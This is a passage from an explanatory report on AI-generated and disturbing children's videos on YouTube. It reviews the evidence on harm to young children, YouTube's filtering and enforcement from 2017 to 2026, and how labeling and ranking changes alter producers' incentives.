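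The definitions differ even more. Papadamou and colleagues would count a video of an actor sticking a giant syringe into Elsa, while the reporters, who were looking for AI visuals, would count a harmless AI animation of the alphabet. Neither group would count the other's example. Woods and colleagues would probably have rated the alphabet video as shallow teaching with too many effects. AI-made videos could become more common while frightening ones became less common, and none of these studies could detect both changes.

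To see a trend, someone would have to repeat one method, with the same search terms and definitions, every year or so. Kapwing's two tests come closest, but they were on different platforms.

All the simulations also leave out how much children watch. In the Elsagate set, the suitable videos had substantially more views than the disturbing ones, and Xue and colleagues found that distressing clips had fewer views and likes than others. A few very popular songs may make up most of what a toddler watches. In that case, the share of bad videos in a list of recommendations would overstate their share of viewing time.

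YouTube could answer most of these questions from its own records. It knows which videos it offered on each account and in what order, whether the viewer or autoplay started each one, and how long each one ran. It also knows how often it recommended a video before removing it. For accounts that mainly play videos labeled "made for kids", it could work out what share of recommendations were for videos its reviewers later rejected. It could do this for every year since 2014, and separately for the YouTube Kids app.

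YouTube does not reveal to outsiders how often it recommends a video, so Wei, Yang and Chen (2026) had to use view counts as a substitute in *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, a study of channels that star children. Viewing histories from parents help, and since February 2025 families have been able to share them for YouTube Kids too. But a history lists only what a child watched, not what YouTube offered and the child ignored.

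Even YouTube could only estimate how often young children were led to these videos, because when a toddler watches on a parent's account, the company has to guess the viewer's age from the videos.

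## What is known about harm to children

The view counts of the biggest channels show that their videos did well with the recommender. It is much harder to establish whether the videos also failed the children who watched them, as the charge of optimization gaming requires. In 2023 the American Academy of Pediatrics wrote that "very little is known" about YouTube's effect on children, because most researchers had studied the quality of the videos instead. Research on video quality has since become more detailed. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) uses 26 labels for the risks in AI videos, but these labels do not measure how the videos affected children.

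Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing young children who watched content-farm videos with children who watched something else. The case for harm therefore depends on older research on television, examples of bad videos and the judgement of specialists. Critics claim that the videos frighten children, prompt them to copy dangerous acts, teach them false things, and harm their attention or learning. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

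### Fright and distress

The direct evidence is mostly anecdotal. Allison Sims, a mother in Texas, told Lajka that she removed YouTube from the family's iPad after seeing Shorts she found disturbing, some of them AI-generated, in her two-year-old daughter's watch history. Lajka does not report how the daughter reacted to them.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, mentions parents whose smart-home devices showed violent videos with familiar children's characters. It also mentions adolescents who felt fear and confusion after AI-suggested videos exposed them to violence and explicit language. Unlike adolescents, two-year-olds cannot describe such feelings to a researcher.

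Research on frightening films and television goes back much further than research on YouTube. *The Impact of "Scary" TV and Film on Children's Internalizing Emotions* (Pearce and Field, 2016) combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.18 between watching such material and problems such as fear, anxiety and poor sleep. The link was stronger in children under ten. This correlation accounts for only about 3% of the differences between children in these problems (0.18² ≈ 0.03), though an average can hide a few children who react very badly.

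Some children's reactions to frightening media last for years. In *Tales From the Screen*, Harrison and Cantor (1999) asked 153 American students about films and programmes that had frightened them when they were young. About 90% remembered one, and roughly a quarter still felt some anxiety about it. The study relied on the students' memories, and the material they recalled was mostly made for older viewers.

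The worst Elsagate videos, with their syringes, blood and screaming, very likely frightened some children. No one knows how many they frightened or for how long.

### Copying dangerous acts

In March 2026 Sullivan described "educational" AI videos that show behaviour that could injure a child who copied it. In "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song", children ride without seatbelts and walk down the middle of a road with cars moving behind them. In "Learn ABCs at Breakfast", a baby eats a fistful of whole grapes, which infants can choke on. Another clip shows a baby eating honey, which can cause botulism in infants, sometimes fatally. Sullivan found none of these videos on YouTube Kids.

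Many of the examples came from Carla Engelbrecht, the children's media producer who counted the output of JoJoFunland. She searched YouTube for "ABC learning for kids" and "alphabet songs for toddlers" and watched any AI slop that appeared, and YouTube then recommended more each day. She found one alphabet video that illustrates the letter E with a realistic-looking teacher eating a raw elderberry, which is poisonous until cooked. Her method shows that such videos are easy to find, but it can't show how common they are because she deliberately influenced the recommendations.

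Engelbrecht fears that children will imitate what they see, and experiments provide good evidence that small children copy people on film. In *Imitation of Film-Mediated Aggressive Models* (1963), Bandura, Ross and Ross studied 96 nursery-school children. Some watched adults attack an inflatable doll in person, some watched the same thing on film, and some watched a film in which a woman dressed as a cartoon cat attacked the doll. A control group saw none of this. The researchers then mildly frustrated each child and left them in a room with toys, including the doll.

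| What the children had seen | Average aggression score |
|---|---|
| Adults in person | 83 |
| Adults on film | 92 |
| Costumed cat on film | 99 |
| Nothing | 54 |

The children who watched the costumed cat scored 83% higher for aggression than the control group, so an absurd costume did not stop them from copying. The film is worryingly similar to the skits with Elsa and Spider-Man. But the experiment is limited as evidence of harm, because the children had the same doll in front of them within minutes and hitting an inflatable doll doesn't hurt anyone.

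The risk from the AI videos also depends on what a child can copy. A three-year-old can run into a road, refuse a seatbelt or take a grape from a bowl. An infant young enough for honey to be dangerous gets it only if an adult provides it, so the greater concern there may be a parent who takes the video as a sign that honey is safe. Neither Sullivan nor Engelbrecht reports a child who was hurt after copying one of these videos. The hazard is plausible and the examples are real, but there is no estimate of how often it leads to injury.

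### Wrong beliefs about the world

Some of the AI videos get the subject in their titles wrong. Sullivan describes a video about vowels that shows consonants, and a song about the 50 American states that spells three of them "Conmecticut", "Oklolodia" and "Louggisslia". The errors may appear only halfway through, so a parent who checks the first few seconds can miss them. Engelbrecht argues that such mixed signals delay learning, and that each delay also delays what the child would have learned next.

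Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, made a related point to Lajka about popular AI clips of animals diving into swimming pools. The animal and the pool could both be real, but they do not belong together, and a small child has to work hard to reconcile them. Barr said such a clip will not help a child learn about "swimming or giraffes or 'G.'" Her Georgetown colleague McCall Booth thinks that children who grow used to realistic but improbable scenes may later find it harder to spot fakes. Nobody has yet followed such children for long enough to test this prediction.

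Research on learning from screens complicates these worries. Children under about two and a half learn much less from a video than from a person who shows them the same thing. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning From Video*, combined studies of children up to age six and estimated the average gap at about half a standard deviation, shrinking as children get older. Heather Kirkorian, who studies early childhood at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Children and Screens, an American organization that advises families, that the way children learn from screens changes dramatically between ages two and three.

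This gap also applies to false lessons. An 18-month-old who struggles to learn the letter G from a good video should also struggle to learn something wrong from a bad one. Preschoolers are more vulnerable because they can learn from a screen but often cannot tell when a video is wrong. However, most of them also hear the right names for letters and colours from adults, which works against the errors in a garbled video.

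The closest experiment, *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), introduced young children to a "SmartBot" that could produce images and texts. It did not test videos, and its small sample came from one prosperous American city. This claim has the clearest examples of bad videos of the four, but the least evidence about what children learned from them.

### Lost attention and lost learning

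Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who has studied children's recommendations and toddlers' viewing, is most concerned about attention. At the Brookings discussion, she analysed a clip in which an ice cream cone turns into a baby animal, among sparkles, an explosion and a pregnant vulture. She explained that small children have weak control over their attention, so anything bright and new draws their eyes. This helps them learn about real objects, but a video can also hold their gaze this way without much thought on their part. Radesky told Lajka that in the worst case such videos overload a child.

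The best-known experiment used an ordinary television cartoon. In *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television on Young Children's Executive Function* (2011), Lillard and Peterson randomly assigned 60 four-year-olds to spend nine minutes watching *SpongeBob SquarePants*, watching a slower, more realistic cartoon, or drawing. They then tested executive function, which includes self-control and holding things in mind. In one task, children could have a few snacks at once or wait for more. The *SpongeBob* group waited about two and a half minutes on average, and the other groups waited at least four.

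Lillard and colleagues later tried to separate the effects of a show's speed from those of its strangeness. In an experiment with 80 four-year-olds, reported in *Further Examination of the Immediate Impact of Television on Children's Executive Function* (2015), only shows full of impossible events lowered the children's scores, whether the shows were fast or slow. If that holds more widely, impossible events such as a horse hatching from an egg may tax a child more than quick cutting does. But the researchers tested children straight after viewing, so the lower scores could reflect temporary tiredness rather than lasting damage.

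Claims of lasting effects are based on correlations. Horetski (2025), in *New study reveals TikTok & Instagram content actually “rots” your brain*, reported on *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus*, an analysis by Nguyen and colleagues of 71 papers with 98,299 participants. The analysis found a correlation of −0.34 between short-video use and performance on measures such as attention and self-control. It covered teenagers and adults, and the correlation may arise because people who already find it hard to concentrate watch more short videos. Barr told Lajka that there are still few studies of short videos and young children, though she thinks the clips move too fast for children under five and are too short for a story.

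Lost learning is easier to estimate, because researchers know what good programmes can achieve. *Effects of Sesame Street* (Mares and Pan, 2013) combined studies of more than 10,000 children in 15 countries and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. That figure reflects regular viewing, so a child who regularly watches meaningless songs instead of *Sesame Street* could lose a benefit of about that size. The loss is smaller, or perhaps zero, for a child who would otherwise have watched nothing.

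Radesky also worries that low-quality videos crowd better ones out of the feed, which would reduce learning even for children whose parents look for good videos. This loss would not show up in engagement figures. Children and Screens' *Guide For Early Child Development and Media Use* (2025) includes the heading "Don't Mistake Child Engagement for Learning".

### The study that Euronews reported

In August 2026, Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026) attributed its headline to a new study, which could have given readers the impression that researchers had measured the harm. The study it cited is *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026), the short GNET essay on violent fruit and vegetable cartoons that Pugnana wrote with two colleagues at ITSTIME, an Italian centre that studies terrorism and security.

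The essay is based on monitoring TikTok and included no study of children. It argues from the imagery and comments that such clips could make violence seem normal and draw some young people towards extremism. It does not state how many videos were examined or how they were chosen. It uses "brain rot" for the cultural and psychological effects of fast, meaningless media, but it does not use the phrase "cognitive decline" and gives no test results.

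The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’ and violence* notes that the research behind the claim had no cognitive testing, no sample of children and no control group. It also says the researchers wrote "in the conditional throughout", which is not quite accurate. Pugnana and colleagues do write that the clips "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting to emulate", but elsewhere they state without qualification that AI slop pushes users towards increasingly extreme material. They offer no viewing data for this, and neither of the simulations that looked for such a drift on YouTube found one in disturbing or violent material.

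### What paediatricians advise

Doctors have to advise parents before the experiments are done, and their advice has mostly been cautious. In a guide, the American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents of young children to avoid AI-generated and highly sensationalized content and warns against short videos, according to Lajka. For toddlers, it recommends keeping YouTube cartoons to a minimum and making a playlist of good videos. It says programmes such as *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood* can teach facts, healthy habits and ways to manage emotions.

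The American Academy of Pediatrics' policy statement of January 2026 puts more of the burden on companies. The academy's summary, *A Child-Friendly Digital World*, says platforms should turn off autoplay for children by default and let families switch off algorithmic feeds and videos that no human has reviewed. Tiffany Munzer, the statement's lead author, blamed a business model designed to keep users engaged as long as possible. Gallagher (2026), in *AAP Guidance on Kids and Today's Digital Ecosystem*, lists "creepy content" and shocking content among what the academy wants families to screen out.

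The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) goes further. It advises that children under five see no AI video content at all and says such content has "no benefit". No experiment supports a claim that sweeping, and Syeda Jaria Hassan, the former teacher who makes AI songs in Pakistan, would dispute it. The advice is easier to defend as a precaution, because families lose very little by avoiding AI videos.

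Dana Suskind, a surgeon and paediatrics professor at the University of Chicago, makes the boldest claim. She wrote in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that AI slop causes "brain stunt" and may "literally wire the brain incorrectly". Every experience affects a young child's brain to some degree, but this does not show that these videos leave a measurable deficit.

### How different is this from television?

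Hassan's defence, that children's television also relies on visual effects, has more support than her critics usually admit. The cartoon that shortened children's patience in the 2011 experiment was a professional production with writers and animators. In another of the 2015 experiments, an educational show full of impossible events lowered four-year-olds' scores as much as an entertaining one did. Parents have also complained about loud, repetitive programmes for as long as such programmes have existed. If noise and nonsense harm children, they did so before content farms existed, though the farms may have increased the supply of such videos.

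Most farmed videos are also dull rather than disturbing. Zero to Three, an American organization for the care of infants and toddlers, describes AI children's content as often silly and catchy but without much substance. The toddlers' viewing histories that Woods and colleagues collected fit this description. They are fairly good evidence that much of this viewing gave children little beyond amusement, but weak evidence that it harmed them. Amusement has some value, and a good deal of television would also fail a strict educational standard.

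There is also little evidence that AI animation is in itself bad for children. *A novel approach to exploring infant gaze patterns with AI-manipulated videos* compared how infants aged 12 to 14 months looked at altered and original recordings. The researchers described it as the first study of its kind and expected no systematic difference. *Enjoyment of AI-generated stories blending art and science* concerns preschoolers' attitudes to the environment, and its stories were made for teaching. Neither study used the kind of video that a content farm uploads every half hour.

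Watching with an adult can change what a child takes from a bad programme. David Lowenstein, the former PBS Kids executive, told the Brookings audience that as a boy he loved *The Dukes of Hazzard*, an American series full of sexist portrayals of women. His mother let him watch but had him stamp his foot whenever he noticed one. This requires a parent in the room and a child old enough to follow the game, but parents often give toddlers YouTube because they are busy.

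Researchers could run much of the missing experiment without frightening children. They could show one group of three-year-olds AI-generated alphabet songs for a few weeks, show a second group the same amount of *Sesame Street*, and show a third group neither, then compare how many letters each group learned.

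## Finding and removing the videos

YouTube can delete a video, restrict it to adults or keep it out of the YouTube Kids app, but first it has to find the video. People upload hundreds of hours of footage every minute, according to PPC Land (2026), so software does most of the searching.

### How YouTube screens a video

On the main site, a video normally goes online before any person at YouTube has watched it. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, complaints come from YouTube's own software, members of its Priority Flagger programme, and ordinary users. According to *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (Gkolemi, Markatos and colleagues, 2022), a channel can then receive a warning, followed by strikes. The first strike restricts the channel for a week, the second restricts it for two weeks, and a third within 90 days closes it.

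YouTube closes a channel at once for severe abuse, or if the channel exists only to break the rules, as many spam accounts do. Closing a channel also removes all its videos. One edition of Google's report lists 4.9 million closed channels and 72.8 million videos removed with them.

This process depends on someone noticing the video and on the video breaking a rule. A two-year-old will not report a video, and a parent cooking dinner may not see what is playing. A tedious AI-generated song about the alphabet may not break any rule.

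The YouTube Kids app is stricter, because a video has to pass a filter before the app includes it. PPC Land describes the process, based on answers that YouTube published in April 2026. The filter checks the thumbnail, the title and the video itself, and a problem in any of them keeps the video out. Human reviewers check samples of the filter's decisions, and engineers use the mistakes to adjust it.

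Random sampling catches common mistakes but often misses rare ones. If 1 in 1,000 of the videos that passed the filter is bad, a reviewer who checks 300 of them at random has a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Parents can report a video, and if reviewers agree with the report, they remove the video from the app for every child. Blocking a video or channel removes it only from one child's profile.

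According to Google's *What videos are available in YouTube Kids*, videos on the app's home screen get additional human review, while an algorithm picks search results and recommendations. Children are therefore likely to see the most thoroughly checked videos when they open the app, and less thoroughly checked ones when they search or follow recommendations.

Parents can turn off search, which is supposed to limit the child to channels that YouTube Kids has verified. But Google's *Important info for parents about YouTube Kids* also says that recommended videos appear whether search is on or off, and that they "always draw from the complete set of videos" in the app. These statements seem to conflict. In the safest setting, a parent must approve everything in advance, the child cannot search, and the app recommends only approved videos.

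The app's rules cover many of the methods producers used in 2017. Google's *Content policies for YouTube Kids* prohibits misleading thumbnails, titles stuffed with keywords, videos focused on product packaging, and any "mash-up of kids themes with no relation to one another". The "Wrong Heads" video would break at least two of these rules. But the rules apply only to the app, and most of the two-year-olds who regularly watched YouTube in the American Midwest study used the main site.

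### The purge of November 2017

On 22 November 2017, YouTube vice president Wright announced the company's plan and reported that it had closed more than 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos. It had also begun to let only logged-in viewers over 18 watch videos that combined family characters with adult themes. Five days later, YouTube gave VICE News much larger figures for the preceding week.

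| Action | YouTube's figure |
|---|---|
| Accounts closed | More than 270 |
| Videos removed | More than 150,000 |
| Videos on which it closed the comments | More than 625,000 |
| Videos that lost their advertising | Nearly 2 million |
| Channels that lost their advertising | More than 50,000 |

For every video that YouTube removed, about 13 others lost their advertising but could stay online. The totals behind this ratio also cover the clean-up of videos of real children and the predatory comments under them.

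YouTube had already removed advertising from 3.5 million videos since June, under a rule against showing family characters in violent or offensive scenes. In *YouTube Has Deleted Hundreds Of Thousands Of Disturbing Kids' Videos*, Montgomery puts the new total at 5 million, though it could be closer to 5.5 million, depending on whether YouTube's counts overlap.

YouTube had known about some of these videos since at least September, when a video producer complained to it, according to Montgomery. Volunteer moderators told the BBC that the system for reporting predatory comments had not worked properly for more than a year. YouTube made the largest removals after Adidas, Mars, Hewlett-Packard and other companies paused their advertising. It could evidently remove a very large number of videos within days, though nobody outside the company knows how many harmless ones it removed by mistake.

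In December, Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, promised in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform* to bring the number of people working on content that might break the rules to more than 10,000 in 2018. These people would work across Google on every kind of prohibited content, not just in children's videos.

Even ten thousand people could not have watched everything. If users upload 300 hours of video a minute, they upload 432,000 hours a day. Ten thousand people watching for eight hours each would get through 80,000 hours, less than a fifth of that day's uploads.

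Wojcicki put more hope in software, which YouTube had used against violent extremism since June. Software had been the first to flag 98% of the extremist videos that YouTube removed. The share of all extremist videos that it found is unknown, because nobody counted those that went undetected. Wojcicki also reported that YouTube had removed more than 150,000 extremist videos since June, a total easily confused with the number of children's videos removed in November.

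In mid-2021, Gkolemi and colleagues looked up the 929 children's videos that Papadamou and colleagues had labelled disturbing, and found that 58.8% were still available. About 80% had been available in May 2019, so YouTube and the uploaders were still removing them, but slowly. YouTube had closed only 28.5% of the channels that posted them.

Gkolemi and colleagues call this a lack of action, which is partly unfair because the label "disturbing" also covered mild material that YouTube had never banned. But some of what remained was plainly unsuitable, such as a cartoon called "Hans and Elsa 'GETTING INTIMATE' in the Bath Tub", which had two million views and was still available in May 2022.

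### Why most flagged videos are harmless

Suppose 1% of 100,000 videos are bad. A filter catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,900 | 10,800 |
| Passed | 100 | 89,100 | 89,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The filter classifies nine out of ten videos correctly, but only 900 of the 10,800 it flags (8.3%) are bad. Harmless videos outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If a person spends five minutes checking each flagged video, the checks take 900 hours, or one hour for each bad video found. If YouTube deletes every flagged video without checking, it removes 11 harmless videos for every bad one.

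Engineers can set the filter to flag only the most suspicious videos. If it then catches 60% of the bad videos and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it flags just 1,590 videos, 38% of which are bad. But it misses 400 bad videos instead of 100.

False alarms matter less in the YouTube Kids app, because children can do without 9,900 harmless songs. The first filter would cut the share of bad videos there from 1% to 0.11%. A child who watched 20 videos a day would still see about eight bad ones a year if every video were equally likely to come up.

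These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real share of bad videos. A classifier's performance can change a lot when bad videos are rare. Papadamou and colleagues' classifier, for example, did well in tests but apparently missed most of the disturbing videos in ordinary recommendations.

Gkolemi and colleagues tried to identify suspicious channels instead of individual videos. Their classifier used details such as a channel's country, keywords and description. Even with only the information available when a channel opens, it had an 87% chance of ranking a randomly chosen channel that had posted a disturbing video above one that had posted only suitable videos. But 46% of the channels in the original data had posted a disturbing video. The share across YouTube is presumably far lower, so most of the channels it flagged there could be innocent. The researchers sensibly propose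 using it to direct moderators' attention, not to close channels.

Some videos are hard to judge even for a person who has watched them. Wright's examples included cartoons made for adults and a video of an adult in a character costume, possibly filmed at a comic convention. Both may be fine on the main site but wrong for a four-year-old.

### How producers get past a filter

A filter also changes what producers upload. According to Montgomery, producers in 2017 got unsuitable videos past YouTube's filters by adding popular search terms such as "learn colors" to the titles. Once the software starts flagging such titles, producers can change the words, the thumbnail or the character. As with the recommender, they don't need to know how the filter works, because they can upload several versions and see which ones stay up.

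Suppose each version of a video has a 90% chance of being caught, independently of the others. A producer who uploads 20 versions then has an 88% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.9²⁰). Generative AI has made the other 19 nearly free to make. YouTube's strikes are meant to penalize producers when their videos are caught, but they also give producers a reason to spread their videos over many channels. If engineers retrain the filter only on the videos it caught, it gets better at recognizing versions it already catches.

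Producers can also choose how to classify their videos. Gkolemi and colleagues note that the "made for kids" label speeds up YouTube's checks. Of the channels that had posted only suitable videos, 25% had set the label for the whole channel, compared with 3% of those that had posted disturbing ones. Fairplay's *AI-Generated Content for Kids* (2026) cites Wired's investigation of AI cat videos, which found that many of the channels did not use the label but gave some of their videos tags such as "#familyfun" and "#disneyanimatedmovies".

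According to PPC Land, YouTube promises to update the YouTube Kids filter "promptly" when an unsuitable trend appears on the main site, but does not specify a timeframe.

### Subtler faults than violence

Many AI videos contain nothing that YouTube forbids. In July 2026 researchers at three Chinese universities published *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*, which tested whether AI models could spot less obvious problems. They collected 605 AI-generated videos from TikTok, RedNote and YouTube, using tags related to AI and to children. Three specialists with backgrounds in child education drew up 26 risk labels in six categories, labelled every video independently, and discussed their disagreements.

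The most common labels included distorted bodies, wrong ideas about the body, dangerous behaviour that children might copy, missing safety warnings and confused logic. Racial or cultural discrimination and online security risks were much rarer. A filter for blood or nudity would miss most of the common problems.

The researchers scored each model by how well its labels matched the specialists'. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the specialists' labels that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

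| Model | 26 labels | Six categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with the researchers' method | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| GLM-4.6V-flash | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.05 | 0.13 |

In the researchers' method, a small model examines a video in stages. One copy of the model generates questions about possible risks, a second answers them from still frames, and a third decides whether more evidence is needed. A fourth writes the report, using guidelines from the specialists. Most of the improvement came from the repeated questions, which alone raised Qwen's score on the 26 labels from 0.24 to 0.43. The guidelines alone raised it to 0.36.

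Some mistakes arose because the system analysed only 64 evenly spaced frames per video. In a ten-minute video, that is about one frame every nine seconds, so a disturbing image shown for two seconds would have roughly an 80% chance of being missed. The system also misclassified a cartoon pig's stiff walk as abnormal behaviour.

Stronger models than these existed by the end of 2026 and might do much better. The test contained only AI videos, so it did not measure how many false alarms the models would raise on ordinary children's television. Even if a model found every distorted body, YouTube would still have to decide what to do about the videos. It can remove a video for showing violence, but its main rules do not forbid faults such as an extra leg on a horse.

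### Enforcement in 2026

At the start of 2026, YouTube took action against some of the largest AI channels. Sixteen of those Kapwing had listed lost their videos or disappeared. Together they had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, and IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* cites an estimate that they earned about $10 million a year from advertising. These channels made AI slop in general, not only videos for children.

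YouTube removed 11 of the 16 channels for breaking its rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams, and suspended one from the Partner Program, according to *Youtube top ai channels removed kapwing* (2026). The owners renamed, hid or deleted the others, although some headlines implied that YouTube had closed all 16.

YouTube had also used its spam rules in the older cases. Of the channels in Gkolemi and colleagues' data that had posted disturbing videos, YouTube had closed 17.7% for spam and deceptive practices, by far the most common reason for closure. These rules let YouTube close a content farm without deciding whether its videos harm children, but they are less useful against a producer who uploads one frightening cartoon a week.

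YouTube also acted on examples that journalists sent it. Lajka reported that after The New York Times asked about five AI channels for children, YouTube suspended all five from the Partner Program and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It also removed three other videos from the app. On the main site, it removed a video in which animals change colour after someone chases and injects them, but similar videos remained on the same channel. In March, after Sullivan published the examples of children without seatbelts and babies eating whole grapes, YouTube closed seven channels.

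In an interview for *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026), Rachel Franz of Fairplay called this a "Band-Aid approach." She argued that the 2017 purge had shown YouTube could find and remove such videos on a large scale, and that it should not wait for researchers to point out a few channels. The pattern is real, but journalists mostly report what happened to the channels they asked about. YouTube closed 12 million channels in 2025, and the press could have prompted only a tiny fraction of those closures. YouTube has not revealed how many of those channels made videos for children.

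When YouTube closes a channel, its owner can still open a new one. In May, Tubefilter (2026) wrote that the AI channels "pop up faster than YouTube can deal with them".

Other creators complained that YouTube had punished them wrongly. The animator Nani Josh, who had more than 650,000 subscribers, lost his channel in November 2025 for alleged spam or scams, which he disputed, according to *YouTube responds to AI concerns as 12 million channels terminated in 2025*. Many creators suspected that AI moderation was at fault. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, responded that AI would make enforcement more precise. Nobody outside the company knows the error rate, but if YouTube closed only 1 in 1,000 of the 12 million channels by mistake, that would be 12,000 channels.

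### Why AI cartoons need no label

Since 2024 YouTube has required creators to disclose some uses of AI. According to Tubefilter, they must do so when a video makes a real person appear to do or say something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* exempts anything clearly unrealistic, "such as animation or someone riding a unicorn through a fantastical world".

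The labeling rule exempts most AI videos for toddlers, so parents who want to avoid them get no warning. A label would also mean little to a child who cannot read. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop adults from mistaking a fake for the truth, because adults know that a cartoon of a horse hatching from an egg isn't real.

In May 2026 YouTube made the labels on realistic AI videos more visible by placing them directly below the player, or on top of the picture in Shorts. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) also announced that software would label realistic AI videos whose creators had not disclosed the use of AI. Creators can contest these labels except in a few cases, such as videos made with YouTube's own AI tools.

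For animated videos, any disclosure still appears only in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. The automatic labels do not cover YouTube Kids, according to *AI content to be automatically labeled on YouTube* (2026). A label alone does not change how often YouTube recommends a video or whether the video can earn money.

Parents have also been able to set the time limit for Shorts to zero since February 2026, PPC Land reports. This blocks the whole feed, where The New York Times found many AI clips, so no one has to identify them. In YouTube Kids, parents can also block a channel, though its producer can open another. The app's filters don't help children who watch on an ordinary YouTube account, as Allison Sims's two-year-old daughter did on her mother's.

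### Fairplay's demands and YouTube's answer

In its letter of 1 April 2026, Fairplay asked YouTube to:

- label all AI-generated content clearly
- ban it from YouTube Kids
- ban AI-generated "made for kids" videos from the main site
- stop recommending AI-generated content to anyone under 18
- give parents a switch to turn it off, even in search results
- stop investing in AI-generated videos for children

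Some of the letter's evidence is weak. It says the most-watched AI slop channels "targeting kids" earn $4.25 million a year, but that figure matches Kapwing's estimate for Bandar Apna Dost, the monkey channel, which has a general audience. Like several news reports, the letter also treats The New York Times's 40% figure as typical, though it came from a single session.

The criticism of the labels is stronger, because Fairplay found that YouTube seldom labelled videos as AI-generated even when they had "AI" in the title. YouTube also needs to be able to identify AI cartoons to meet the other demands, such as banning them or letting parents switch them off.

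Identifying AI videos may be easier than identifying disturbing ones, if only because they are more common. Suppose 40% of 100,000 children's videos were AI-generated, and a filter again caught 90% of its targets and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. It would flag 42,000 videos, and 86% of them would be AI-generated, compared with 8.3% in the earlier example. But it would also flag 6,000 videos made without AI. A ban on AI videos would remove carefully made ones along with the slop, and would leave up any disturbing cartoon drawn by hand.

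In response, YouTube spokesperson Boot Bullwinkle told Gioino that the company limited AI-generated content in YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels". Bullwinkle added that parents could block channels and that YouTube was developing AI labels for the app, but gave no date. The claimed limit is hard to reconcile with Lajka's report that AI videos were easy to find in the app, and with YouTube's removal of the three examples she sent.

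YouTube's later changes to AI labels have only partly met Fairplay's first demand. After the changes in May, the company began labelling AI-generated music in October (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*). In November, Oisin was still advising viewers who wanted to see less AI content to limit their time on Shorts or pay for YouTube Premium, which at least removes AI-generated adverts.

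## Changing what the system pays for

A filter has to find each bad video separately. YouTube can also make whole types of video less profitable, so that fewer people bother to make them. A producer's profit on a video is

profit = views × income per view − cost of making the video

YouTube can reduce these videos' views by recommending them less, and their income by withholding advertising. It has much less influence over the cost of making them, which generative AI has cut to almost nothing. Most of these measures still require software or reviewers to recognize the videos, so the problem of detection remains.

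### Advertising on borrowed characters

On 1 June 2017, five months before the scandal, YouTube expanded its list of content that could not carry advertising. One addition was "inappropriate use of family entertainment characters", according to MarTech's *Google updates YouTube creator guidelines for ad-friendly content* (2017). YouTube made the change in response to advertisers, some of whom had left the platform after The Times of London found adverts on extremist videos. Wright later explained that the rule on family characters applied even to comedy and satire.

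The rule reduced a producer's income but not the views, because the recommender could go on offering the videos to children.

By late November YouTube had removed adverts from 3.5 million videos under the rule, but that figure doesn't show whether producers made fewer such videos as a result. Enough of these videos remained in November to cause a scandal, so the deterrent was probably weak. If YouTube catches half of the offending videos before they earn anything, the average income per video halves, but a video is still worth making if it costs less than half of what it would normally earn.

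### The ranking change of July 2019

In early July 2019 YouTube changed its ranking of children's videos, which affected how many views each channel got. A spokeswoman said the change helped people find "quality family content", but the company would not explain how it defined quality. It pointed to a guide advising creators against repetitive clips that looked like the work of content farms, but said the guide did not determine recommendations.

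Producers noticed the effects at once. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2019) describes large gains and losses in views within weeks. Views of Woolly and Tig, a British series about a girl and her stuffed toy, rose by 156% in 30 days. Finger Family Songs and Videogyan, two of the mass producers in Bridle's essay, lost more than 25% of their views in a month, although Videogyan said it had seen no major change.

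Other losses are harder to defend. Nathan Laud, a British animator who described his cartoon songs as educational, lost about 80% of his daily views, mostly because YouTube recommended his videos less. YouTube told him that it had found no problem with his channel and that everything was "working as intended". Another creator posted a chart showing a 98% fall in three days.

Meanwhile, some mass producers were growing. Melissa Hunter, who runs a consultancy for family channels, found a surge in brightly coloured nursery-rhyme videos with Arabic or Korean captions. Heather Kirkorian, the early-childhood researcher, watched two of the channels and judged them harmless but badly suited to how toddlers learn, with rapid speech, loud music and a lot of text. YouTube said the channels' growth had nothing to do with the ranking change.

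These examples show that YouTube could redirect a great deal of traffic within days. They are poor evidence that children got better videos, because they cover only a few channels that journalists or consultants happened to notice, and views also rise and fall for other reasons. To test the change properly, someone would have to rate a random sample of recommended videos from before and after it.

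### The settlement and the made-for-kids label

The next change came from a privacy case. On 4 September 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle allegations that they had violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) by collecting children's personal information without their parents' consent. They agreed to pay $136 million to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and $34 million to the state of New York. COPPA restricts the collection of data from children under 13, including through the cookies that advertisers use to track people across the internet.

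According to the complaint, YouTube told the toy company Hasbro that it was the "#1 website regularly visited by kids", but told an advertising company that it had no users under 13. The settlement required YouTube to build a system for channels to identify which of their videos were for children, but not to improve those videos or change which ones it recommended.

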